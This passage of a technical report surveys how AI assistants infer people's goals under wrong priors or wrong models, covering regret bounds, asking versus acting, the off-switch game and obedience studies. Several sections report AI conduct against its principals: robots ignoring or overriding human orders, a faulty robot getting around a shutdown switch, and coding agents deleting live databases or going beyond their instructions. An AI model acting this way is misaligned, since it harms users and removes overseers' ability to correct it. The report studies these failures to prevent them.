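| Same as on the other | 40 | about 140 |
| 10 | 100 | about 2,000 |
| 1 | 195 | up to 10,000, everything at stake |

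A designer can get a very strong guarantee for the favored option with a modest loss in performance when feedback is full, but under partial feedback the same guarantee can ruin the result if the other option is better.

A rough argument shows why. Suppose the other option is worse than the favored one by an amount Δ. To keep regret below 10, the assistant can try it at most 10/Δ times. But if the option is instead better by Δ, the assistant needs about 1/Δ² trials to detect that, which is more than 10/Δ when Δ is below 0.1. It may therefore miss an advantage of nearly 0.1 per round, or nearly 1,000 points over 10,000 rounds. Lattimore's formula gives 2,000, but the theorem holds only up to constants, so the two results are consistent.

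Lattimore also gives a method that comes within a constant factor of the best possible trade-off. It subtracts each option's permitted regret, divided by *n*, from the option's estimated value. When *n* is 10,000, a permitted regret of 1,000 lowers the estimate by 0.1. In simulations with two options and 5,000 rounds, this method did much better than an even-handed one when the favored option was the better of the two, and much worse when it wasn't.

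Thompson sampling follows the same pattern in Liu and Li's simple case, where the product of its two regret formulas is *T*. They also compared it with EXP4, which weights experts but learns only from the option it chose. When EXP4 is tuned to exploit the prior, it has a similar worst-case limit, apart from logarithmic factors. A better algorithm may improve the constants, but it can't remove the trade-off in worst-case guarantees.

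### Trying things the prior advises against

The most direct remedy is to try every option now and then, whatever the prior. In EXP4, a parameter γ controls how much the assistant explores, and the limit on regret is proportional to

*KT*γ + (1/γ) ln (1/*p*)

The first term is the loss from exploring, and the second is the loss from learning too slowly. With two options and 10,000 rounds, setting γ to 0.24% makes their sum about 52 when the prior probability of the truth is 0.99, but almost 2,000 when it is 0.01. Raising γ to 1.5% makes the sums about 301 and 607. More exploration restores the logarithm, but it also means more unwanted suggestions, even for people whose goals the prior predicts well.

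When people can do the task themselves, the assistant can sometimes learn more by letting them. The filing program could leave one document in fifty for the user to file, and learn exactly where the user wanted each one. The user would have to file 2% of the documents, but that is easier to accept than having 2% filed in the wrong place.

An assistant that meets many people can also explore with some of them to learn a better prior for the rest. Simchowitz and colleagues show that two or more random suggestions per person can be enough to learn it. But halving the error in the prior takes about four times as many people, and the number of people needed grows at least with the square of the number of options. The limit on lost reward also grows with the square of the interaction length, *H*. If interactions become twice as long, keeping the same limit requires a quarter of the error, which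 takes about 16 times as many people.

In an experiment with six options and ten rounds per person, an assistant that had explored with 5,000 simulated people did about as well afterwards as one with the right prior. Another assistant learned only the average quality of each option, not which options tended to suit the same people, and its score leveled off much lower. The comparison leaves out the poorer suggestions that the first 5,000 people received so that later users could have better ones. That tradeoff is harder to justify when the early users don't know about it.

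### Asking

The assistant can get evidence by asking a question instead of making a run of bad suggestions. In the music example, a truthful answer about whether the listener prefers folk would replace about 460 folk songs. Fern and colleagues believe their approach could handle questions with a small amount of look-ahead, but they didn't test this.

An assistant that doesn't plan ahead has no reason to ask questions. Thompson sampling picks a possible type of person and acts as if that type were certain, which leaves it nothing to ask about. In the example with the special article, it finds the useful information only because the article might also be the best one to show. Methods that plan ahead can choose an option for the information it would provide, and in one of the experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues they did substantially better than Thompson sampling.

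Planning ahead doesn't fully solve the problem of a bad prior, because the assistant uses that prior to estimate how useful an answer would be. If it is almost certain that a listener prefers jazz, it expects the answer to be "jazz" and sees little point in asking. An assistant that is confidently wrong is therefore the least likely to ask, even though its user would benefit the most. A designer can address this with a hedged prior or a rule that the assistant must ask every new user once, though the rule also interrupts users whose goals the assistant had guessed correctly.

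## When a wrong guess does harm

When an assistant can delete files, send messages or move a robot arm, a wrong guess can leave people worse off than no help at all. This report has so far assumed that an unwanted offer does no harm, which is reasonable for folder suggestions but not for these assistants.

### Counting mistakes and counting harm

Limiting the number of mistakes limits the total harm only if the harm from each mistake is also limited. With 16 goals and a uniform prior, the coarsened-posterior rule makes at most four wrong guesses. If the assistant is suggesting folders, the person has to look at no more than four wrong suggestions. But if it is deleting folders that nobody has backed up, the first mistake may do all the damage, and the limit on further mistakes would then be no help.

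Even when the cost of each mistake is limited, making few mistakes may be the wrong aim. Suppose that in the corridor with sixteen rooms, opening the right door still earns 1 point, but opening a wrong one disturbs somebody and costs 9. These are the average scores per visitor:

| Assistant | If the log is right | If all rooms are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the log | 0 | −66.6 |
| Minimizes the largest number of refusals | −8.9 | −0.9 |
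| Opens no doors | 0 | 0 |

Neither active assistant beats the one that does nothing, because both open a door at every step. When mistakes do harm, an assistant also needs a rule for when to do nothing.

### Act, ask or hold back

Suppose an assistant has one guess about what the person wants. Acting on it gains *b* if the guess is right and costs *c* if it is wrong, while holding back gains and costs nothing. If the guess is right with probability *p*, acting is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. A Bayesian assistant therefore acts when

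*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*)

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 9, the assistant must be more than 90% sure for acting on its guess to help on average. Using the log, the corridor assistant is exactly 90% sure at every door, so trusting a correct log only breaks even.

The minimax-regret assistant, which prepares for the worst case, doesn't use *p*. Say it acts with probability *a*. If the guess is right, its expected regret is (1 − *a*)*b*, the benefit it misses by sometimes holding back. If the guess is wrong, its expected regret is *ac*. Raising *a* lowers one of these and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

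(1 − *a*)*b* = *ac*, which gives *a* = *b*/(*b* + *c*) and a regret of *bc*/(*b* + *c*)

With the same numbers, the assistant acts one time in ten and guarantees an expected regret of 0.9, barely better than always holding back, which has a regret of at most 1. Few people would want an assistant that deletes a folder one time in ten for such a small improvement.

Asking a question can work much better. Suppose answering takes time worth 0.2 points to the person, and a truthful answer shows whether the guess is right.

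| Choice | Score if the guess is right | Score if it is wrong | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −9 | 9 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Act one time in ten | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ask, then decide | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The regret from asking equals the loss caused by the question itself, so asking has the best guarantee whenever that loss is below 0.9. Increasing *c* hardly changes this limit. An assistant that holds back can lose only the benefit of acting, so *bc*/(*b* + *c*) stays below *b* however large *c* becomes.

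### Why a confident assistant doesn't ask

A Bayesian assistant decides whether to ask by comparing the price of the question with its expected benefit. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes this rule for language-model agents, which ask only if some question is worth more than it costs. In our example, an assistant that would otherwise act expects to lose (1 − *p*)*c* through mistakes, and one that would otherwise hold back expects to miss *pb*. A question that settles the matter is therefore worth the smaller of the two:

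min(*pb*, (1 − *p*)*c*)

The value of asking peaks at 0.9 when *p* is 0.9, and falls quickly as the assistant becomes more confident. At *p* = 0.99 the question is worth only 0.09 points, less than the 0.2 it takes to ask, so the assistant acts without asking. If the prior is right, skipping the question saves 0.11 points on average. But if only half of such guesses are right, acting loses 4 points on average, while asking would have gained 0.3.

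A hedged prior makes the assistant ask. Mixing in an even chance with weight ε = 0.1 lowers its confidence from 99% to 94.1% and raises the value of the question to 0.53. The hedge loses 0.11 points each time if the original prior is right, but prevents an average loss of 4.3 points if only half the guesses are right. It also keeps the assistant from being more than 95% sure before it sees any evidence, whatever its original prior. The assistant therefore won't act without evidence or an answer if a mistake would do more than 19 times as much harm as a correct guess would do good.

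An assistant can watch the person for longer instead of asking, but some behavior doesn't reveal which goal the person has. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that if a move is among the best for two goals, seeing it can't make an assistant certain of either one, however reliably the person acts. In the block-building example, a literal assistant that starts out undecided becomes only two-thirds sure when it sees a block at the side, well short of 90%.

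An assistant can also learn what a person wants by acting, if the person can correct the result. The system built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compares asking first with acting first, and counts what the user's correction would teach the assistant as part of an action's value. If someone can move a misfiled document in two seconds but needs five to answer a question about it, the assistant should file the document even if it is unsure. This reasoning fails when the action ends the task or destroys something, because a correction then comes too late.

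### Keeping options open

The simplest protection against irreversible mistakes is to forbid the actions that cause them. In the kitchen study, for instance, the researchers did not let the assistant pour. But a designer can't list every such action, and many do their harm indirectly. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step can limit which corrections are possible later, so the harm it does includes everything that follows from it.

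In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) work out what an assistant should do if it can start work now but will learn the goal only later. They compare the assistant to a driver without a passenger, who should wait within easy reach of many likely customers. They call the problem a delayed-specification game and prove that, until the goal is known, the best policy balances the reward it collects, averaged over the possible goals, with its ability to achieve whichever goal the person reveals.

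If the person is equally likely to reveal the goal at every step, with probability ρ, the assistant can treat the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process in which each state is worth

(1 − ρ) × its average reward + ρ × the average of the best total reward achievable from it

It also discounts the future by an extra factor of 1 − ρ. This removes the hidden goal from the planning problem, which makes it far easier to solve.

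In one test world, an agent on its way to a target square can push a crate into a corner, where it will stay for good. An agent rewarded only for reaching the target has no reason to avoid this. Suppose this shortcut saves 1 point but loses 20 if the person being helped turns out to need the crate. The shortcut is worth taking only if fewer than 5% of people will need the crate. An assistant whose prior puts the figure at 1% will take it, and if the real figure is 30%, the assistant will lose 5 points on average. Keeping options open therefore protects only the goals to which the prior gives enough probability.

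Turner and colleagues warn that if an assistant values its own ability to achieve many goals, it might preserve that ability by stopping people from correcting it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot has a reason to accept correction. The robot is considering an action that might help or harm a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person, who knows what the action is worth to them, either allows it or switches the robot off.

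If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other choices, because the person blocks only harmful actions. With our two outcomes, the advantage of waiting is min(*pb*, (1 − *p*)*c*), the same as the value of a free question. This advantage is positive as long as the robot thinks both outcomes are possible, and it shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain.

People make mistakes, however, so a robot may sometimes do better by ignoring them. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 9 as before. A robot that is 99% sure of its action should still wait, but one that is 99.9% sure should go ahead. If the second robot is overconfident and only half of its proposals are good, it loses 4 points per action on average, whereas waiting would have gained 0.25.

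A robot is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer its passenger an off switch. In their simulations, the robot achieved most when its uncertainty matched what it really knew. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, so making a robot as unsure as possible is no solution. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

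### Obedience under a wrong model

In the off-switch game, the person can only allow or stop an action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a setting where the person orders a particular action at each step, and the robot infers their preferences from the orders and decides whether to obey. If the person sometimes gives poor orders, a robot with a correct prior and a correct model of the person does better on average than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying.

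The robot's advantage over one that obeys every order can disappear when its model of the person's preferences is wrong. In simulations, those preferences depended on ten features of each action. A robot whose model left out some of these features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Hadfield-Menell notes that a robot with an incomplete model keeps making such mistakes indefinitely. A robot that also considered irrelevant features obeyed more often than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

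A Bayesian robot may overrule even the first order it receives because its prior favors different preferences. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot can avoid this by ignoring its prior and choosing the preferences that best explain the orders so far. If the designer allows for strong enough preferences, such a robot obeys any first order that would be the best choice for someone. Its actions also don't depend on its estimate of how often the person makes mistakes, provided that mistakes become rarer as they become more serious, in the way the model assumes.

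The robot can use the same property to test its own model. It obeys the first ten orders unconditionally, and for each one it checks whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would lead it to obey. If they often wouldn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, robots that used this test did better than the others when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

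*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that a robot's willingness to accept correction is least reliable when people most need it. In one example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 points to half of people and −50 to the other half. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. In 5% of cases, a faulty robot meets someone whom the risky action harms, and it takes that action whatever they say. These cases lower the average score by 2.5 points, and nobody can gain more than 2, so the robot does more harm than good on average.

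Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to comply. If a designer wires a shutdown switch so that it always works, the person can ask for the safe action, stop any robot that does something else, and gain 0.9 points on average. This fails if the robot finds a way around the switch. Carey notes that a wrong prior over goals can cause the same failures as the sign error.

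This is a good argument for fixed rules about dangerous actions, such as always asking before deleting anything that has no backup. Such rules still work when the prior is bad.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

Waiting to help until the goal is clear also has a drawback. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) measured it in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* by comparing two kinds of help for people steering a robot arm by joystick. "Blending" picks the most likely target and helps only once that target is probable enough, which in these experiments meant once the arm was close. The other method keeps a probability for every target and helps from the start by choosing movements that are useful for many of them.

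In the first experiment, ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the method that used all the probabilities (p = 0.006) and moved the joystick less. Yet they tended to prefer blending, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for the other method, although the difference from neutral was not statistically significant. They felt significantly more in control with blending. One participant learned to work faster with the other method but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

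The preference reversed in a harder task. Twenty-three people used a joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food, and the joystick could control only two directions of movement at a time. Blending gave no help 69% of the time because its estimate of the person's goal was too uncertain, and it took 29 seconds on average to start helping. The other method began by turning the fork to point down and moving it towards the plate. These movements were the hardest part of the task and were the same for every bite. People were faster with the other method, succeeded more often, and ranked it above blending (p = 0.006).

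An assistant thus does not always have to choose between guessing and waiting, because it can start with whatever all the likely goals have in common. The participants' preferences suggest that people accept some loss of control when the help is worth it. They were less forgiving of a fully automatic version, which was the fastest but picked the bite itself. One participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". With the more helpful method, if the camera had located a bite slightly wrongly, the arm kept moving back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it.

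### Whether language-model agents ask

Language-model agents, which carry out instructions by running commands and using other software, face these choices every day. The threshold *c*/(*b* + *c*) implies that an agent should need more certainty as mistakes become more harmful. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 69 software-maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how clearly it identified the target, and whether a mistake would be contained or would spread and be impossible to undo.

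Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent affected the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 56% to 68% of the runs in which it acted. Unclear targets caused most of the wrong-target errors. The agents acted almost as often when there were signs that a mistake would be serious. The researchers had turned off requests for permission, so the agents' own judgment was the only safeguard.

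Newer models are more careful when they can see a reason for doubt. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents irreversible tasks, such as canceling a named customer's flight reservation, and varied what a search revealed about a second customer with the same name. The table shows how often the agents acted, for 36 earlier systems from many vendors and three newer ones (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra).

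| What the search shows | Earlier agents | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, the only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The newer models always looked up the second reservation when the search counted it, but they canceled the one they could see when nothing indicated another. Zhao and colleagues prove that better reasoning alone cannot prevent this mistake. If an agent's searches return the same results whether there are one or two matches, it is equally likely to act without asking first in either case. It can protect against the mistake only by asking every time or using a better search tool.

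Being able to undo an action didn't make the earlier agents more open about their doubts. When the researchers gave 13 of them a way to restore what they had changed, the more cautious ones acted more often. Of the 12 that acted despite a count showing two matches, 11 told the user about the other match in at most half of those runs.

Agents can complete more tasks when they ask about missing details, but some don't ask. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed important details from office, programming and tool-use tasks, and let agents question a simulated user who knew them. On the tool-use tasks, five leading models of early 2026 asked in 50% to 97% of runs. With the option to ask, the share of tasks they completed in at least one of three attempts rose by 21 to 32 percentage points. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its success rose from 69% to 91%, while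 Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Pu and colleagues also varied how much of a burden a question would seem to place on the user. When they described the user as a busy executive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions over 300 runs, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 16.7 points compared with not asking. When they described the user as ready to answer, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The extra questions each added about half as much progress, as one would expect from an agent that asks the most useful questions first.

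Timing also matters, because an answer can't reverse what the agent has already done. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 of 100 sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23. Their first questions came, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through the work, respectively.

Agents are worse at asking what they must not do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and four harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools) on 48 tasks. With complete instructions, the agents completed 77% of the tasks and kept to the rules about what they could access or change in 99% of runs. When the instructions left out the goal, they completed only 14% of the tasks. When the instructions left out the rules, they still completed 78%, but kept to the rules in only 5% of runs.

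Not all of these violations can fairly be called careless, since nobody had told the agents the rules. But the agents rarely asked. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions they did ask would have raised success by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the rules were missing. Agents tend to stop and ask when they lack a goal, but they can keep working without knowing a rule, so they may never notice that they are relying on a guess.

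### Instructions read too broadly

Similar mistakes have happened outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. In 50 of them, the agent understood the task but took it too far. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which an agent, reportedly working on a company's test environment, deleted the live database and its backups. We can't estimate how often this happens from such reports, because nobody counts the times when an agent guesses correctly.

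An agent can also learn to be reckless from a user who was being reasonable. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a file they had added that morning. The agent asks for confirmation, and the user tells it to go ahead without checking. The agent then saves a note for future sessions that the user prefers action over confirmation "even for irreversible actions". The user had only waived confirmation for one unimportant file, where a mistake would have done little harm, but the note applies however serious a mistake would be.

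## When the true goal is missing or the person is modelled wrongly

Every limit on regret so far rests on the assumptions that the person's goal is on the assistant's list and that the assistant knows how someone with each goal would behave. Both can hold even when the prior is badly wrong. But some people have goals the designer never thought of, and people also act out of habit or misjudge what their actions will do.

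A goal missing from the assistant's list has a prior probability of zero, so the limit of log 1/*q*(*g*) refused offers is infinite for anyone who has that goal. The relative entropy is also infinite, even if only one person in a thousand has it. The other 999 keep their individual limits, so the assistant may still do well on average, but the person with the missing goal has no such limit. A hedged prior doesn't help, because it spreads its uniform share only over the listed goals.

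### Growing confident in a wrong goal

Suppose a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards something on a table. The assistant's list contains a mug on the left and a bowl on the right, which it considers equally likely. The person wants a glass straight ahead, which isn't on the list. These are the chances of each push of the joystick:

| What the person wants | Left | Forward | Right |
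|---|---|---|---|
| Mug (listed) | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Bowl (listed) | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Glass (not listed) | 5% | 90% | 5% |

The person pushes forward five times. Each push is four times as likely for someone who wants the mug as for someone who wants the bowl, so the odds for the mug rise to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, and the assistant is 99.9% sure that the person wants the mug. But someone who wanted the mug would begin with five forward pushes only about once in 3,000 attempts. Bayes' rule compares the listed goals only with one another, and rescaling their probabilities hides how badly they all fit the pushes. If the glass had been on the list with a prior probability of 1%, the same five pushes would have raised it to 97%.

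More evidence makes this worse. If the person keeps behaving in the same way, the probability the assistant assigns to the mug approaches 1, because the predictions for that goal are closer, in relative entropy, to what the person does. Occasional slips are less serious, since an assistant that weights goals can recover from them as long as the right goal is among those it considers.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, produced the same effect with a simulated robot arm. The robot had been given two possible goals, and the researchers steered it along an ideal path to a third that it had not been given. The probability it assigned to one of its two goals quickly approached 1. A robot that took control in proportion to that probability would have left the user with none. The arm in the food experiment of Javdani and colleagues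 made a similar mistake when the camera got a bite's position wrong, because the real position was, in effect, missing from its list of goals.

Adding more candidate goals does not always help. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a person at the center of a grid, trapped by four blocks that only the assistant could move. When the assistant considered two possible goals and one of them was right, the person always reached the goal. When the right goal was missing, the person succeeded in 55% of trials, and when the assistant treated every square as a possible goal, in only 50%. In the failures, the assistant moved a block onto the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so the two stayed stuck.

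### Wrong models of behavior

Even with the right goal on the list, an assistant can misread the person. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a reward function from someone's behavior. A reward function scores every step, so it can represent trade-offs as well as a single destination. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed the three usual models of how people act on their rewards:

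- Optimality: the person always takes a best action.
- Boltzmann rationality: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the total reward that would follow if the person acted perfectly from then on. The larger β is, the more reliably the person picks better actions.
- Maximal causal entropy: the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works out how far real behavior can depart from each model before an assistant with unlimited observations infers a reward function with the wrong best policies. The optimality model tolerates no departure. The Boltzmann model tolerates quite a lot, as long as the person takes the best actions more often than the others in every situation and takes every action sometimes. An assistant using it can learn correctly from someone who takes the best route 60%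 of the time, provided they sometimes take each of the other routes. If the person usually takes a worse route out of habit, the assistant wrongly concludes that they like that route. The causal-entropy model tolerates more than the optimality model but less than the Boltzmann model.

A stricter test requires the inferred rewards to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best ones. On this test, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β, and the causal-entropy model tolerates only a wrong weight on its entropy bonus.

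None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor, which measures how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.95, and they can give up 950 points now to get 1,000 points at the next step. The delayed reward is worth 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 points to them, so they are indifferent. An assistant that assumes a factor of 0.96 will infer from this indifference that the later reward is only about 990 points, which is 1% too low. If it then plans with the correct factor, it will calculate that the exchange loses about 10 points, and will sacrifice something the person values at 1 point to avoid that loss.

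Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct inferred rewards. They had presumed in the 2022 paper that it would. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all policies identically. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred rewards about 0.5 away from the true ones, which makes the two nearly unrelated. The same is true if the assistant is slightly wrong about the effects of actions.

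### When better models give better inferences

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it also begins with a bad case. It proves that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small difference between a person's behavior and the assistant's model of it can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

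In their example, a person chooses a point between 0 and 1, and the assistant sees one choice. Someone with a certain unusual goal is extremely fond of a tiny interval. The interval is so narrow that the person's behavior looks almost exactly as the assistant expects, but the one choice the assistant sees falls inside it. Hong and colleagues consider this coincidence unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks would have to match the specific data the assistant collects.

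They then proved that the error shrinks along with the error in the model if behavior responds smoothly to rewards:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/*c*) × relative entropy between the person's behavior and the model

Here *c* measures how sharply behavior depends on the reward, and the relative entropy is an average over the situations the person encounters. The smoothness condition roughly means that as a reward rises, an action can't become less attractive and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

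They also bound the relative entropy that results from a wrong discount factor, but the bound can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, the bound is 80 nats (about 115 bits), too large to be useful for a choice among four moves.

Their experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down on a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then inferred the position of the pad from the program's behavior. The error in the inferred position fell as the researchers moved their assumed model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation of real players.

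The two sets of results differ mainly because they cover different reward functions. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including ones with large gains and losses that almost cancel out. In the Lunar Lander experiment, the only unknown was the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate note that if only one step earns a reward, such as entering a particular room, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best. A rough model of behavior may therefore be good enough for an assistant to identify someone's destination, but the assistant needs a much better model to infer how someone weighs many rewards.

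Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards, which is the measure Hong and colleagues use. Two reward functions with tiny values and opposite signs are numerically close, but each reverses every preference the other implies.

### Inferring biases along with goals

An assistant could try to learn how a person deviates from rational behavior while it learns what they want. But different combinations of goals and biases can explain the same actions. A tourist who visits only nearby museums may like those museums best, or may never have considered the distant ones. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate the two from a single set of observations. The assistant therefore needs some assumptions about which biases are possible.

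De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, designed an assistant that makes such assumptions and gives advice instead of acting. "Zero-shot" means that it has no earlier data about the person's rewards or biases in this problem. It works in four steps:

1. It starts with probabilities for different combinations of rewards and biases.
2. It simulates many possible people, drawn from those probabilities, to find advice that will help or will reveal something about the person.
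3. The person picks their own favorite action, then either keeps it or switches to the suggested one. The better they think the suggestion is, the more likely they are to switch.
4. The assistant updates its probabilities for both the rewards and the biases.

In the first test, simulated people planned a day trip from 100 sights. About half of them had an anchoring bias and would not consider adding a sight more than 500 meters from their current route. From the 18th interaction on, people with this assistant had significantly better plans than people with assistants that inferred their preferences and then took over. Two other versions of the assistant, one that assumed everyone had the bias and one that assumed nobody did, both did significantly worse than the original after 11 interactions.

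The second test involved managing stocks of three products, with simulated people who were too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand. These are the average scores over 20 runs:

| Who makes the decisions | Score |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 123.7 |
| Assistant, after watching the person for ten steps | 165.6 |
| Person, with advice | 185.5 |
| Assistant that knows the person's rewards | 187.6 |

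The simulated people followed the assistant's own model of them, and the assistant had to infer only the model's settings. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when that model is wrong, so the assistant still depends on a list, this time of biases. They did see signs of false confidence about rewards. The assistants tracked a sample of reward functions too small to cover every possibility, and later in the day-trip test their estimates had little uncertainty but large errors. Giving advice limited the harm because the simulated people could reject bad suggestions. This would protect people less if their biases made them accept bad advice.

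### Noticing that no listed goal fits

In the joystick example, the warning sign was that even the best listed goal made the person's pushes very unlikely. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) built a test around this sign in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Most systems fix β, the number that sets how reliably people choose good actions, but their robot estimates it for each listed goal. If every estimate is low, the person looks erratic whichever goal the robot assumes, so the list is probably incomplete.

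Zurek and colleagues used the same idea to decide who should control a robot arm. For each listed goal, the robot compares the cheapest path from start to finish with the cheapest path that includes the movements so far. If the difference in cost is *L*, the estimate is

β = *tk* / 2*L*

where *t* is the number of time steps and *k* is the number of dimensions in a movement. The person's share of control is 1/β for the most likely goal, or all of it if β is below 1. Suppose the arm has seven joints and has moved for ten steps. If the extra cost is 5, then β is 7 and the person keeps one seventh of the control. If the extra cost is 50, then β is 0.7 and the robot leaves the person in full control.

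Eleven people tried this method in a simulation, along with ordinary blending based on the distance to the most likely goal. When the robot knew the goal, the new method did no worse than blending. When people wanted to reach a goal the robot didn't know, or to pour from a cup, the new method required significantly less effort (p = 0.0005) and led to significantly smaller errors (p = 0.005). Blending sometimes forced people towards a known goal and stopped them from pouring at all.

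Handing back control only leaves the person where they would be without an assistant. To improve on that, the robot asked for five demonstrations of each new task and added what it learned to its list. Afterwards, pouring took significantly less effort with the robot's help than without it. For the simpler task of reaching a new place, the help reduced effort but not errors. The method can mistake a very clumsy user with a known goal for someone with a new one.

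The opposite mistake occurs when a listed goal happens to explain behavior that has a different purpose. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm so that it would not spill coffee on them. The robot's model included the distance to a laptop but not the distance to the person. From one starting position, the robot correctly found that nothing in its model explained the movements. From another, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people were protecting the laptop. A longer list of goals makes this mistake more likely, because almost any short piece of behavior will fit one of them.

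### Reserving probability for an unlisted goal

An assistant can also include "none of these" among its hypotheses. Bobu and colleagues did this with a robot that people corrected by pushing it. The robot started with a 50% probability that its model could explain a push, then revised it based on how efficiently the push changed something in the model. The lower the probability, the less the robot learned from the push, and at zero it would ignore the push. In a study with 12 people, this significantly reduced errors when the correction concerned something missing from the model, and made no significant difference when nothing relevant was missing.

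In the joystick example, suppose the assistant gives 10% of its prior to "something else" and assumes that a person with an unlisted goal is equally likely to push in each of the three directions. After five forward pushes, the probability of "something else" rises to 74%, and the assistant can stop steering towards the mug. If the person wants the mug and pushes left four times and forward once, that probability falls to about 1%. As with a hedged prior, reserving 10% adds only 0.15 bits to the limits for the listed goals.

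With this version, the assistant can work out when to stop but not how to help. Universal coding improves on it by letting the "something else" hypothesis apply Laplace's rule to the pushes so far, rather than treat all directions as equally likely. Five forward pushes then raise the hypothesis's probability to 97%, and under it another forward push has a probability of 75%.

If the assistant always offers to help with the push it considers most likely, each refusal uses up at least one bit of code length. A person who pushes forward 100 times in a row therefore refuses at most 15 offers, and in fact refuses only the first three. This limit holds even though the person's goal isn't on the list, but it is useful only when their behavior is regular enough to predict without knowing its purpose. It also doesn't account for the harm from a wrong movement.

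### Helping without inferring a goal

An assistant can also help by giving the person more options. Empowerment measures how much control someone has over what happens next. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach within a given number of steps. Someone who can reach four places has an empowerment of 2 bits, and opening a door to four more raises it to 3 bits.

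Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that operates several doors. It opens the doors that lead somewhere new, but gains nothing by opening one that is too small for the person or leads somewhere they can already reach.

In Du and colleagues' grid experiment, an assistant that maximized empowerment helped the trapped person reach the goal in every trial. But the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 with an assistant that inferred the goal from a correct list of two, and 1.9 with an oracle. The researchers note that switching to empowerment would also have worked in the trials where goal inference failed, because the assistant would have moved the block off the square the person wanted. They leave combining the two methods to future work.

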